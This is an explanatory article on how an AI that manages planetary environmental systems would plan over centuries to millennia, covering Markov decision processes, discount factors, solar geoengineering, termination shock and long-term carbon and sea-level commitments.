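# Long planning horizons for an AI that manages planetary systems

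## What an AI managing a planet's environment would do

Environmental management means steering a natural system, such as a fishery, a forest or a river basin, towards conditions that people want. At the scale of a planet, the system includes the climate, the oceans, the ice sheets and living things. Some choices about it, such as how much carbon to emit, have effects that last for centuries or millennia, and whether to dim sunlight could become another such choice. An artificial intelligence (AI) manager has the authority to choose or adjust interventions in a planet's environment, rather than only advising the people who choose them.

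No AI manages a planet's environment. AI does forecast the weather, detect methane leaks in satellite images and help balance electricity grids, and some writers have argued for or against giving it a larger role.

### The management loop

*Taming the Technosphere in an Age of AI Ascendency and Information Plenitude* (Turner, 2025) lists what managing the Earth system requires: monitoring, a model that incorporates the observations and helps with planning, and a deliberative body that decides. Adding action and a check on its result turns this list into a loop: observe, model, choose an action, act, measure what happened, and repeat.

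Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposed way of cooling the Earth by placing reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, with an effect similar to that of volcanic eruptions. It is a convenient example because it has roughly one control, the amount of particles injected, and one main measure, global average temperature. *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science office, puts warming at 1.4°C above pre-industrial levels by 2025 and around 2°C by 2050 on current emissions. If governments agreed to hold warming at 1.5°C, the particles would have to offset about half a degree by mid-century.

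The manager starts by observing. Readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft are patchy, so it has to combine them into one consistent picture. *From observations to forecasts* (ECMWF, 2026) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts does this for the weather. Data assimilation combines the readings with a short-range forecast to estimate the state of the atmosphere, and the next forecast starts from that estimate. A cooling programme would need a similar estimate of how many particles are aloft, how large they are, and where they are.

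The manager then runs the model forward under several candidate doses. *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026), an interview with the head of a non-profit that maps gaps in the science, mentions a factor-of-two disagreement on basic aerosol physics. An error of that size in the model could make the chosen dose much too high or too low.

Once the manager has chosen a dose, aircraft release the particles. They typically stay in the stratosphere for 12 to 18 months, according to Roberts, compared with days to weeks for sulphur pollution in the lower atmosphere. The manager therefore cannot quickly undo a mistake. The programme must also keep renewing the layer, since a sudden stop would let the suppressed warming return.

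The planet differs most from the thermostat in how hard it is to measure the result. If the year after an injection is cool, the cause may be the particles or a natural swing in the climate, such as the El Niño cycle in the Pacific. Michalak and Platt (2026), in *The Algorithmic Planet*, point out that this internal variability makes the effect of any outside influence hard to isolate in a short record, and that nobody can rerun the experiment because there is only one Earth. They give aircraft condensation trails as a smaller example of the same problem. Satellites can detect the trails, so an AI system can learn to predict where they will form. But nobody can directly measure how much warming a given trail caused, since that would require observing the same sky without the flight.

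When the measured temperature differs from the expected one, the manager has to decide whether to set a new dose, improve its model or wait. Controllers that handle this for aerosol cooling have so far run only in simulated climates.

### States, actions and rewards

Computer scientists often model such a loop as a Markov decision process, in which each action in a given state yields a reward and sets the probability of moving to each possible next state. The state is a description of the system at one moment, and the reward is a number that scores how well things went in that time step. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. An optimiser is a procedure that searches for the policy with the highest total reward.

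In an invented example, a forest is either intact or degraded. Each year that it is intact, people can either conserve it or clear part of it. Clearing yields slightly more than conserving, but each year of clearing carries a 5% risk that the whole forest becomes permanently degraded.

| State | Action | Reward this year | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Conserve | 4 | Intact for certain |
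| Intact | Clear | 5 | 95% intact, 5% degraded |
| Degraded | None available | 1 | Degraded for certain |

The better policy depends on how much later years count. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each year of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward next year counts 0.9 times as much as the same reward now, and a reward the year after counts 0.81 times as much.

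With those weights, the total future reward starting from an intact forest is 40 for conserving and about 37.6 for clearing. If γ is lowered to 0.8, the totals become 20 for conserving and about 21.7 for clearing, so clearing becomes the best policy even though the forest, the risks and the yearly payoffs are the same. Under the clearing policy, the chance that the forest is still intact after a century is about 0.6%. An optimiser with γ at 0.8 that accepts this is correctly maximising its discounted reward.

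The Markov assumption is that the odds of what happens next depend only on the present state and the present action. For the cooling programme, the state therefore has to include more than today's temperature. Last year's particles are still aloft and reflecting sunlight, so the state has to include them, along with the heat in the oceans and anything else through which the past still affects the climate. Existing instruments measure some of these poorly.

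A deeper objection is that environmental problems may not fit a Markov decision process at all. In *Position*, a paper on what she calls planet-centred AI, Pérez-Ortiz (2026) borrows a distinction from planning theory between tame and wicked problems. Turning a wind farm's turbines to get the most energy is tame because the goal is clear, the system has stable boundaries, and a meter shows whether the change worked. In a wicked problem, people disagree about the goal, interventions change how the system behaves, and trial and error is unsafe. She considers climate change wicked. One can still model it as a Markov decision process, but the reward function then hides a political dispute and the transition probabilities include guesses.

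### Three degrees of delegation

People can hand over more or less of the loop to an AI. An advisory AI forecasts, monitors or compares options, and people make the decision. An adjusting AI changes an intervention to meet a target that people have set. For example, governments settle on 1.5°C, and the system picks the dose from month to month. A target-setting AI would also decide whether 1.5°C is the right figure, or whether temperature is the right thing to hold steady. In the terms of the forest example, people write the reward and an adjusting AI supplies the policy, while a target-setting AI writes both.

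These distinctions are not sharp. If officials always follow an AI's advice, the AI is effectively in control. Setting a target also leaves many decisions to the AI. POST notes that aerosol cooling might reduce climate risk globally but still increase it in some regions. Two injection plans could therefore reach the same average temperature but distribute the harm differently. An AI instructed to meet a 1.5°C target would choose between those plans, even if no one meant to delegate that choice.

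On 3 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a large constellation of solar-powered AI satellites that would prevent global warming by making "tiny adjustments" to the sunlight reaching Earth (Business Today, *Elon Musk's next frontier*, 2025). This is the best-known recent call for an AI that adjusts a planet's environment. Gizmodo called the idea "totally misguided". The proposal is a social-media post with no published design, so it is evidence of little beyond interest in the idea.

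### What AI does for the environment in 2026

Nearly every system in service today only advises, and weather forecasting is the most developed example. In February 2025 ECMWF began issuing operational forecasts from an AI system that learns from data instead of solving physical equations. It was the first global model of this kind to enter regular service at an international centre. The second version, which went live on 12 May 2026, added forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover. ECMWF (2026) reports that its single-run version outperforms the centre's physics-based model on snow cover and on medium-range waves.

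The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed in December 2025 with a new AI weather system. One 16-day run of its main AI model takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the computing that the conventional model needs, according to Jacobs in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*. This makes it practical to run many forecasts side by side. WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026) quotes a NOAA official on the combined system, which pools 31 AI forecasts with 31 physics-based ones to show how uncertain the outlook is.

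Neither agency has retired its physics-based models, and the AI systems depend on them. A NOAA scientist told reporters that much of the AI models' skill comes from decades of training data that the older models produced.

Monitoring is the other large use. AI systems find methane plumes from oil and gas fields in satellite images, and estimate how much carbon forests and soils take up in places where nobody measures it. Michalak and Platt caution that only about a thousand towers worldwide measure carbon exchange directly, each covering roughly one square kilometre, so whole ecosystems have little data to check a model against.

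Decision support is less mature. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Conclusions and recommendations*, from a 2025 review of AI in sustainability research, mentions AI's help with marine reserves, water planning and early warning of hazards. The review also rated eight fields on the quality of their data and the performance of their AI models. Collective decisions, the step in the loop that an AI manager would take over, came last on both. Only 15 to 23 of the review's authors scored each field, and their scores varied widely, so the ratings are no more than informed opinion.

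The closest thing to an AI manager now in use is software on regional electricity grids. Turner describes it as making automated decisions that link supply and demand, and Michalak and Platt describe systems that charge batteries when wind and sun are plentiful and discharge them at peak demand. These systems adjust towards a target that people chose. They work partly because meters constantly record actual output and demand, so a bad decision shows up quickly. No planetary system gives feedback like that, and no AI controls one. Aerosol cooling does not yet have a deployed programme for an AI to run. Most of the research is computer modelling, and POST reports that the UK government has no plans to deploy it.

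### Hopes for AI stewardship, and objections to it

The hopeful case starts from the claim that people already run the planet and do it badly. In *Planetary Sapience*, Bratton argues that humans have transformed the Earth's ecosystems chaotically and often by accident, and that people know this only because of satellites, sensors and computer models. He thinks this knowledge makes it both possible and necessary to remake the Earth deliberately. He calls this terraforming, a word usually used for making other planets habitable. The intelligence he has in mind combines human and machine thought rather than putting a machine in charge, and its worth depends on the purposes people give it.

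Turner is more cautious in tone and admits that the idea of managing the Earth system has "an obvious air of hubris", but he goes further on one point. He writes that the world has too few institutions that can decide for the whole planet, and that a superintelligent AI might eventually devise better choices about global governance than humans can. His only evidence is that AI can search more options than an unaided mind, an ability that would be just as useful if the AI advised humans instead of ruling them.

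In *AI for climate*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2020) models an argument for an AI ruler on Thomas Hobbes's seventeenth-century claim that only an authoritarian sovereign, the Leviathan, could save people from violent chaos. In this argument, a "Green Leviathan" would use coercion to save people from climate disaster. Coeckelbergh replies that the choice between authoritarian rule and disaster is false, since some states already restrict freedom to a degree for the climate's sake and remain free societies. He concedes that the right degree of restriction is very hard to find, especially globally. In an interview reported in Inquirer's *AI development must be guided by global unity and ethics*, he located the danger less in machines than in people who might use AI to dominate others.

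His other objection would apply to human managers too. If climate change came from a modern desire to control everything, then AI management reinforces that desire, and it may sometimes be better to control less. In 1989 the social critic Ivan Illich had a similar worry, that people would end up administering the ecological commons instead of living within limits. Gardels recalls this worry in *AI Is The Key To Planetary Self-Awareness*, while largely endorsing Bratton.

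People disagree about whether more control over the environment is the solution or the problem, and evidence will not settle all of that disagreement. But stopping human interference with the atmosphere also changes it. Roberts notes that existing sulphur pollution hides around 0.5°C of warming, though estimates vary widely, and that this warming will emerge as clean energy replaces fossil fuels.

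Pérez-Ortiz takes a middle position. She wants AI to help societies explore and argue about possible futures, and regards automated decisions as brittle in wicked problems. Her central hypothesis, which she presents as still to be tested, is that AI systems that pursue efficiency or another narrow goal without regard to wider feedbacks are more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it. As an example, she cites estimates that self-driving cars cut emissions from driving by about 21% on average, but that electric ones could emit about 8% more than ordinary electric cars over their full life cycle, partly because easier travel leads to more of it. Estimates of the extra travel range from 2% to 47%, so the example shows how the effect could arise more clearly than how large it would be.

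An AI manager might itself harm the environment. *Expert Assessment* (2025) concludes that AI will speed up environmental harm unless someone deliberately changes its present course. That finding concerns the AI industry's growth and use, so it might not apply to a carefully built manager.

### What a thousand years adds

Most of this debate concerns the coming decades. A manager whose actions matter for a thousand years faces four further questions, and the first is how much weight to give the future. In the forest example, changing the discount factor γ from 0.8 to 0.9 reversed the best policy, and even 0.9 gives almost no weight to anything a century away.

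The AI would also have to predict how the environment will change. The AI weather forecasts now in use reach about 15 days ahead and can soon be checked against the actual weather, but a projection for the year 3000 can't be checked in time for the result to be useful.

Someone also has to choose the manager's goals on behalf of some forty generations who cannot be asked. People will need a way to change course when those goals turn out to be wrong. The manager might keep to one generation's values long after they have stopped making sense, or its goals might shift without anyone deciding they should.

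## Environmental effects and interventions that last for millennia

The main reason for an AI manager to plan over millennia is that some of the carbon dioxide people emit this year will still be warming the planet in 10,000 years. Reflective particles used to cool the planet are short-lived, so people would have to keep renewing them for as long as the warming they offset persists.

### What happens to a pulse of carbon dioxide

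After people stop emitting a large pulse of CO2, several natural processes remove it from the atmosphere at very different speeds. *Semi-equilibrated global sea-level change projections for the next 10 000 years* (Van Breedam, Goelzer and Huybrechts, 2020) gives rough timescales for these processes. Plants and soils take up some of the CO2 over about a century. The ocean absorbs more over 10 to 1,000 years, quickly near the surface and slowly at depth, because currents take centuries to carry carbon down. The dissolved CO2 makes seawater more acidic, but over 1,000 to 10,000 years carbonate minerals neutralise part of that acidity, which lets the ocean absorb more. The weathering of silicate rocks removes the remainder over 10,000 to a million years.

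A large pulse of carbon dioxide also lasts longer than a small one, because seawater that has already absorbed a lot of carbon can take in less. Clark, Shakun and colleagues (2016), in *Consequences of twenty-first-century policy for multi-millennial climate and sea-level change*, looked at emissions over the next hundred years. Land and sea soon absorb part of these emissions, and 20 to 50% of the rest will still be in the air in the year 3000.

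Temperature falls even more slowly than CO2. While CO2 is rising, the deep ocean absorbs heat, which slows surface warming. Once emissions stop, falling CO2 cools the surface, but the ocean also absorbs less heat, which warms the surface. These two effects roughly cancel for several centuries. Clark and colleagues estimate that 60 to 70% of the peak warming remains after 10,000 years.

Sea level lags furthest behind because deep water and ice sheets take centuries to millennia to respond. The end of the last Ice Age gives direct evidence of this. CO2 and temperature had reached the levels of a warm period by about 11,000 years ago, but the sea rose by roughly another 45 metres over the next 8,000 years.

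### Sea level over the next ten thousand years

Clark and colleagues object to the habit of ending climate projections in 2100, which makes warming look like a problem of one century. They projected four scenarios over 10,000 years, with emissions after 2000 totalling 1,280, 2,560, 3,840 or 5,120 billion tonnes of carbon. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of CO2. Between 1750 and 2013, people emitted about 580 billion tonnes of carbon, and by 2013 they were adding about 10 billion a year. At that rate, emissions would reach the lowest scenario's total in about 120 years.

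The team used two climate models simple enough to simulate thousands of years, then fed the resulting temperatures into models of glaciers and ice sheets. For the main runs, they assumed that doubling CO2 eventually warms the planet by 3.5°C.

Warming reaches about 2°C in the lowest scenario and about 7.5°C in the highest. The sea rises by about 25 to 52 metres within 10,000 years, at times by 2 to 4 metres a century. Most of the water comes from Antarctica, which contributes as much as 24 metres even in the lowest scenario. Greenland keeps some of its ice in that scenario, but loses all of it within about 6,000 years in the second-lowest and within 2,500 years in the highest. In 2010, about 1.3 billion people, 19% of the world's population, lived on land that would be under water in the lowest scenario.

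Van Breedam and colleagues provide a partial check on the earlier projections. They use a single model in which the ice, ocean and atmosphere affect one another as the ice melts, which the earlier projections did not fully include. In this model, sea level rises by 9.2 metres in the lowest scenario and more than 37 metres in the highest. The latter is about 15 metres less than in the earlier study's highest scenario, although emissions are similar. One likely reason is that the Van Breedam model is less sensitive to CO2, warming by only 2.3°C when CO2 doubles.

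Because the models differ this much, a manager should not treat 52 metres, or 37, as a forecast. The direction of change is much more certain. Greenland's ice nearly disappears in every scenario that Van Breedam and colleagues ran, including one with less than 200 billion tonnes of carbon emitted after 2000. The world has already emitted more than that, so following that scenario would now require net carbon removal.

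### What the coming decades add by 2300

Nauels, Nicholls and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments from cumulative greenhouse gas emissions*, estimated how much each period of emissions adds to sea-level rise. They took five standard emission scenarios and, at the start of each decade from 2020 to 2100, cut all the main greenhouse gases to zero. They reduced other pollutants more gradually, because some of them cool the planet and removing them overnight would cause a jump in temperature. They then calculated sea level up to 2300 using a fast model tuned to reproduce the results of slower, more detailed ones, and ran it with 600 different settings to cover the uncertainty.

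Emissions up to 2020 alone raise sea level to about 0.29 metres above its 1995–2014 average by 2300, with a likely range of 0.20 to 0.41 metres. The table gives the middle estimates, in metres, if emissions continue for longer and then stop.

| Emissions stop in | Very strict cuts | Roughly current policies | Very high emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 2050 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
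| 2090 | 0.44 | 1.08 | 3.02 |

If an AI manager compared the strictest emissions policy with the most careless one only up to 2030, it would find a difference in sea level of 3 centimetres three centuries later. If the same two policies continued to 2090, the difference would be more than 2.5 metres. The larger figure is very uncertain, with a 90% range from about 1.5 to 7 metres, mainly because scientists do not know how fast Antarctic ice could collapse. The rise would also vary by place. The land around Oslo is still rebounding from the last Ice Age, fast enough to outpace the rise under strict cuts, while Pacific islands would see about 10% more than the global average.

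Nauels and colleagues ended their sea-level projections at 2300 because they lacked detailed simulations of later centuries to tune their model on. Clark and colleagues estimate that emissions up to 2000 will eventually raise the sea by about 1.7 metres. The two teams used different models, but going by their figures, a planner who looked no further than 2300 would miss more than four-fifths of the rise that past emissions will cause.

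Economists and engineers might argue that a good decision about carbon does not require simulating 10,000 years. Long-term warming depends mostly on the total CO2 that people ever emit, and Clark and colleagues found a similar relation for sea level. A cap on total emissions would therefore provide much of the benefit of a very long plan, and people can measure progress towards it now. This seems right for CO2, although someone still has to look millennia ahead to choose the cap. A cap helps less where the damage depends on a threshold whose level is unknown.

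### How long mistakes take to undo

The value of looking ahead depends on how quickly a mistake shows up and how long it takes to reverse. Both vary greatly across the systems an AI might manage.

| System | How fast a change arrives | How long reversal takes |
|---|---|---|
| Stratospheric aerosols | Cooling begins within months | One to two years after injections stop |
| Fish stocks | Overfishing can cause a collapse within years or decades | Years to decades, and some stocks never recover |
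| Soils | Erosion can strip away centimetres within years or decades | Often a century or more for each centimetre |
| Carbon dioxide | Concentration rises as people emit | Centuries to millennia for most of it, and hundreds of thousands of years for the rest |
| Ice sheets | Centuries to millennia | More than 10,000 years |

Fish and soils vary so much by place that their entries are only orders of magnitude. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992, initially for two years, and did not reopen it commercially until 2024. Even so, a fishery manager can watch a stock decline, cut the catch and learn from the result within a career.

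Waiting for conclusive measurements before acting fails for an ice sheet. An ice sheet is a tipping element, a part of the Earth system that can shift to a different state once it crosses a threshold, and that returns slowly or never. In parts of West Antarctica, the ice rests on ground below sea level that slopes downwards inland, so retreat can cause further retreat. Clark and colleagues note that this may already have started in some places. By the time measurements confirmed it, cutting emissions might be too late to stop the loss.

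People could shorten the time CO2 stays in the air by removing it. This would limit further melting but would not restore ice already lost.

### Cooling that someone has to maintain

Sunlight reflection acts faster than anything else in the table. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection on the geopolitics of geoengineering, notes that aerosol injection could start to lower global temperature within months. The evidence comes from climate models and volcanoes. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the planet by about 0.5°C for more than a year, until the particles fell out of the atmosphere.

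The CO2 would stay in the air throughout a cooling programme, so the people who started the programme would leave their successors a physical commitment, meaning future change or upkeep that past actions have made unavoidable. The successors would have to maintain the cooling, remove the CO2 or let the warming return.

Termination shock is the rapid warming that would follow if a large-scale effort to reflect sunlight stopped suddenly. The physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert, a critic of the technology, expects "catastrophic" warming within a few years of such a stop, according to La Capital's *Una empresa ofrece salvar al planeta del calentamiento global*.

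The severity of the shock would depend on how much warming the particles had been offsetting. If they had offset 0.5°C, and all of it returned over five years, the planet would warm at a rate of 1°C a decade. That is about four times the average rate POST projects up to 2050, which is about 0.24°C a decade. If they had offset 2°C, the rate over the same five years would be 4°C a decade. Plants, animals and farms would have far less time to adjust than if the same warming had arrived gradually.

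The climate can also keep changing while the surface temperature holds steady. In *Kicking the Can Down the Road*, Brody, Visioni and colleagues (2024) simulated a programme that holds the planet at just under 1.4°C of warming, starting in either 2035 or 2045. The later start needed about 20% more sulphur dioxide each year, even after both versions had reached the same surface temperature, because the Earth had absorbed extra heat during the delay. In both versions, the deep ocean kept warming while the surface temperature stayed level.

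The 20% is approximate because the team estimated the 2035 case by interpolating between two other sets of runs. They found few other differences at the surface by 2070, when the simulations ended, but warned that their model may represent tipping points poorly. They did not simulate a sudden stop. The result shows why a manager has to track ocean heat as well as surface temperature.

### How long the cooling would have to last

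Clark and colleagues write that solar interventions would have to continue "for tens of thousands of years without fail" unless people remove carbon from the air. No institution has ever lasted that long. A defensible plan therefore needs carbon removal, and the pace of removal determines how long the plan must run.

A rough calculation is possible because warming rises nearly in proportion to the total CO2 emitted. The best estimate from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. Suppose that net emissions have reached zero and that aerosols are hiding 0.5°C. Then:

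- CO2 to remove = 0.5 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 1,100 billion tonnes
- Time needed at 5 billion tonnes a year = 1,100 ÷ 5 ≈ 220 years

The operators could reduce the dose a little each year as the carbon came down, and stop after about 220 years. Removing 10 billion tonnes a year would shorten this to 110 years, and removing 1 billion would lengthen it to 1,100. The time also depends on the climate's sensitivity. Across the IPCC's likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the 220 years could be anywhere from about 160 to 370.

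The calculation assumes that removing a tonne of CO2 cools the planet as much as emitting one warms it, which may be slightly wrong. It also assumes zero net emissions, which is a more serious problem. Ten billion tonnes of carbon a year is about 37 billion tonnes of CO2, so each further year of emissions at that rate would add about seven years of removal.

Even five billion tonnes a year is very optimistic. Carbon removal now plays a "vanishingly small part" in climate policy, according to The Straits Times' *UN says world must navigate ‘reality’ of 1.5 deg C overshoot* (2026), which covers a September 2026 report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) on how to bring warming back to 1.5°C after passing it. In the report's most optimistic scenario, warming peaks at 1.8°C, according to The Free Press Journal's *World Set To Breach 1.5°C Warming Limit, But Route Back Remains Open* (2026).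 By the same arithmetic, undoing the extra 0.3°C means removing about 670 billion tonnes. Doing that in 50 years would take about 13 billion tonnes a year, unless cuts in methane and other short-lived gases provided some of the cooling.

### Whether a sudden stop is likely

Supporters of research on aerosol cooling can reply that termination shock requires a long interruption, and that a sensible operator would prepare for short ones. If the particles last 15 months on average and a constant fraction falls out each month, the layer would shrink by about 18% in a three-month stop and by about a third in a six-month stop. Spare aircraft and a second supplier could restore it before most of the warming came back. If several countries each kept such a reserve, an accident or attack in one would not end the programme.

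Operators could also phase the programme out deliberately. Phasing out 0.5°C of cooling over 50 years would add only 0.1°C a decade to whatever other warming was under way. This would avoid the shock, but the warming would still happen unless carbon removal kept pace. In *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, asked 22 experts to assess possible deployments. Every deployment they judged defensible came with faster emission cuts, and the think tank concludes that a credible "off-ramp" is also necessary.

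These replies are strong against a technical failure but much weaker against a war, an economic collapse or a government that refuses to continue, because the same event could disable the reserve. The longer the programme runs, the more likely such an interruption becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an interruption too long for any backup is 0.1% a year. Over 220 years, the total chance is about 20%. If the annual chance is 1%, the total over the same period is about 89%. Over 10,000 years, even an annual chance of 0.1% makes a failure almost certain.

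Termination shock therefore looks like a manageable risk for a small, temporary programme and a very serious one for a large programme with no end date. A small programme might become a large, open-ended one if carbon removal fell behind. An AI manager could keep the injections on schedule, but it could not by itself guarantee the aircraft, money or political consent needed to continue them for two centuries.

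### Plans and governance in late 2026

Nobody is yet cooling the planet on a meaningful scale. *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (Mathur, 2026) describes the best-known private attempt, by Make Sunsets, a US start-up that sells "cooling credits" and launches balloons carrying sulphur dioxide. The company has reported releasing about 0.1 tonnes into the stratosphere, an amount the US Environmental Protection Agency called extremely small. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that the company had about 13 months of cash left in December 2026.

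Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, has far more funding. It has raised $75 million and hopes to sell to governments, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). It is developing particles of silica and calcium carbonate to use instead of sulphur. The company estimates that about a million tonnes a year would cool the planet by 0.5°C, at a cost of around $10 billion, according to Último Segundo's *Empresa quer resfriar a Terra usando casca de ovo* (2026).

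Those numbers come from the company, and little independent evidence supports them. La Capital reports that Stardust has tested its particles only in the laboratory. Its six technical papers were still awaiting peer review when Rzeczpospolita covered them in *Start-up chce ochłodzić Ziemię*.

Removing 1,100 billion tonnes of CO2 so that the cooling could end would cost $110 trillion at $100 a tonne, which is cheaper than most methods today. Spread over 220 years, that is $500 billion a year. If the estimated price of the cooling is even roughly right, this is about fifty times its initial yearly cost, so each generation would have a strong financial reason to renew the particles and leave the carbon to the next.

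Scientists disagree about whether solar geoengineering should have any place in climate policy. Mathur reports that, in UNEP's latest assessment, current evidence does not support sunlight reflection as a viable response because there are large gaps in knowledge, uncertain social effects and no global framework for governing it. David Keith, a geophysicist at the University of Chicago, told a New York panel in September 2026 that decades of research had found "no showstoppers" (*Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel*, 2026).

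The two positions are closer than they sound. Keith was speaking of small amounts of cooling, balanced between the hemispheres, and he granted that concerns about governance are legitimate. He has also accused Stardust of greatly exaggerating when it says it is confident that its particles are less risky than sulphur. UNEP's judgement covers institutions as well as physics, and the sceptics have the stronger argument on institutions. Lazard notes that two resolutions on the subject were proposed at the UN Environment Assembly and that governments adopted neither.

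Some preparation is under way without an agreement. The European Union has opened a €35 million tender for research into detecting such interventions and tracing who carried them out. The research would be useful whether or not anyone deploys the technology. But a secret or unilateral programme may not be the most likely danger. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. The Centre for Future Generations drew up four scenarios for 2036, with input from more than 250 people, and in all four, politics could influence the decision more than climate science does.

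A careful research programme on stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would take until at least the mid-2030s. The *SAI Research Roadmap* from Reflective, a non-profit organisation, sets out three phases before any monitored cooling: a review of existing evidence, small outdoor experiments, and tests of how particles spread around the globe. If each phase began when the previous one ended, the three would take 10 to 22 years and cost between about $370 million and $1.4 billion. A government that wanted to act sooner would not be obliged to wait for the results.

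### Terraforming Mars

Making Mars habitable would take longer than any of this. The planet appears to have too little accessible CO2 for a strong greenhouse effect, so proposals for warming it tend to rely on manufactured gases or heat-trapping dust. By rough estimates, the warming would take decades to centuries once production reached full scale, and plants or microbes would need around 100,000 years to make the air breathable. These estimates assume industries that do not exist, so they are much less reliable than projections for the Earth. The gases or dust would also need regular replacement. If that stopped, a Martian colony would face its own version of termination shock as the planet froze again.

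## How the discount factor sets an optimiser's planning horizon

An optimiser could correctly predict that the sea will rise for the next 10,000 years and still choose as if most of that rise did not matter. Its choice depends on the weight each future year has in the total it maximises. In most reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns a policy from rewards, the discount factor γ sets that weight.

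### The discounted sum

Suppose an action leads to rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on in successive time steps. The optimiser scores the action by the sum

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

According to the introductory text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one mathematical reason for keeping the discount factor γ below 1 is that the sum of discounted rewards then stays finite even if it runs forever, as long as the rewards have an upper limit. If every year brings a reward of 1, the total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. With γ at 1, a good policy and a slightly better one could both have infinite totals, which wouldn't show which policy is better.

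The other reason is computing time. A standard algorithm estimates the value of each state and then improves the estimates in repeated passes. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. Cutting that error tenfold takes at most 22 passes at γ = 0.9, about 230 at 0.99 and about 2,300 at 0.999.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that some applications treat γ as an artificial setting that helps the algorithm converge. Engineers therefore have a reason to prefer a lower γ that is unrelated to how much the future matters. This does little harm in a video game, but in an AI manager the same setting would determine whether outcomes in the year 3000 affect its plans.

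Poor data is another reason to plan with a shorter horizon. *POMRL* (2022) distinguishes the γ a system plans with from the γ people use to judge the result. If the system has estimated its model of the world from few observations, planning with a γ lower than the one used for judging can give better results, because errors in the model affect its plans less. The best planning horizon grows as data accumulate. So a manager that people judge over a thousand years might do better with a shorter planning horizon, but it would then need some other protection against slow damage, such as the cap on total emissions.

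### The effective horizon

The number 1/(1−γ) is also the effective horizon, roughly the span that holds most of the weight in the sum. The first n steps hold a share of 1−γⁿ of the total weight. When n equals 1/(1−γ) and γ is close to 1, γⁿ is about 0.37, so the steps within the horizon hold about 63% of the weight. At γ = 0.99 per year, the first 100 years hold 63% and the first 300 years hold 95%.

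*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a small chosen share of the weight. For a share of 1% and a γ of 0.99, the horizon is 459 years. Under either definition, the weight fades gradually, without a cut-off date.

The table shows how much a loss counts compared with the same loss now.

| γ per year | Effective horizon | Loss in 100 years | Loss in 1,000 years | Loss in 10,000 years |
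|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 years | 0.006 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 years | 0.37 | 0.00004 | Practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 years | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 years | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A small increase in the annual discount factor γ, from 0.99 to 0.999, makes a loss in 1,000 years count about 8,500 times as much. If the loss starts in 1,000 years and never ends, the same increase raises its total weight from the equivalent of a day and a half of undiscounted loss to the equivalent of 368 years.

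*General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that no effective horizon is long enough for every task. Lengthening the horizon a little can also make a decision worse. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one option gives successive rewards of 0, 50 and −50. Its value is 50γ − 50γ², which is about 0.5 when γ is 0.01, 12.5 when γ is 0.5, and 0.5 again when γ is 0.99. The most short-sighted planner barely counts the gain, and the most far-sighted one also counts the loss, which nearly cancels it. Similarly, extending an AI manager's horizon from five years to thirty might make it favour a project more if the project's benefits come in year 20 and its damage in year 100.

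One can also read γ as the chance of surviving each step. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) treats discounting as equivalent to a risk, at every step, that the process ends and rewards stop. A γ of 0.99 then means a 1% risk each year. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic analysis of extinction risk, concludes that a greater danger of extinction makes people discount more, which weakens their incentive to prevent it. A manager's designers could avoid part of this problem by putting any risk the manager can influence into the transition probabilities rather than γ. Reducing the risk would then raise the manager's expected total reward.

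### Why the time step matters

The discount factor applies once per time step, so the horizon in years that a given γ sets depends on how long a step lasts. If engineers switched an AI manager from yearly to monthly decisions and left γ at 0.99, its horizon would shrink from 100 years to 100 months, a little over eight years. With daily decisions, the horizon would be 100 days, which is shorter than the time most particles from an aerosol injection stay in the atmosphere.

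Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, correct for step length by raising γ to the power of the step's length. A yearly γ of 0.99 becomes 0.99^(1/12), or about 0.99916, for monthly steps. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) instead starts from the desired horizon and sets γ to 1 − (step length / horizon). For monthly steps and a horizon of 1,000 years, that is 1 − 1/12,000, or about 0.99992.

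The correction keeps the horizon fixed but does not make learning easier. Tallec and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the effect of a single action on the total reward shrinks in proportion to the time step. One month's aerosol dose makes little difference to a thousand-year sum, so a small error in the estimated values can put the candidate doses in the wrong order.

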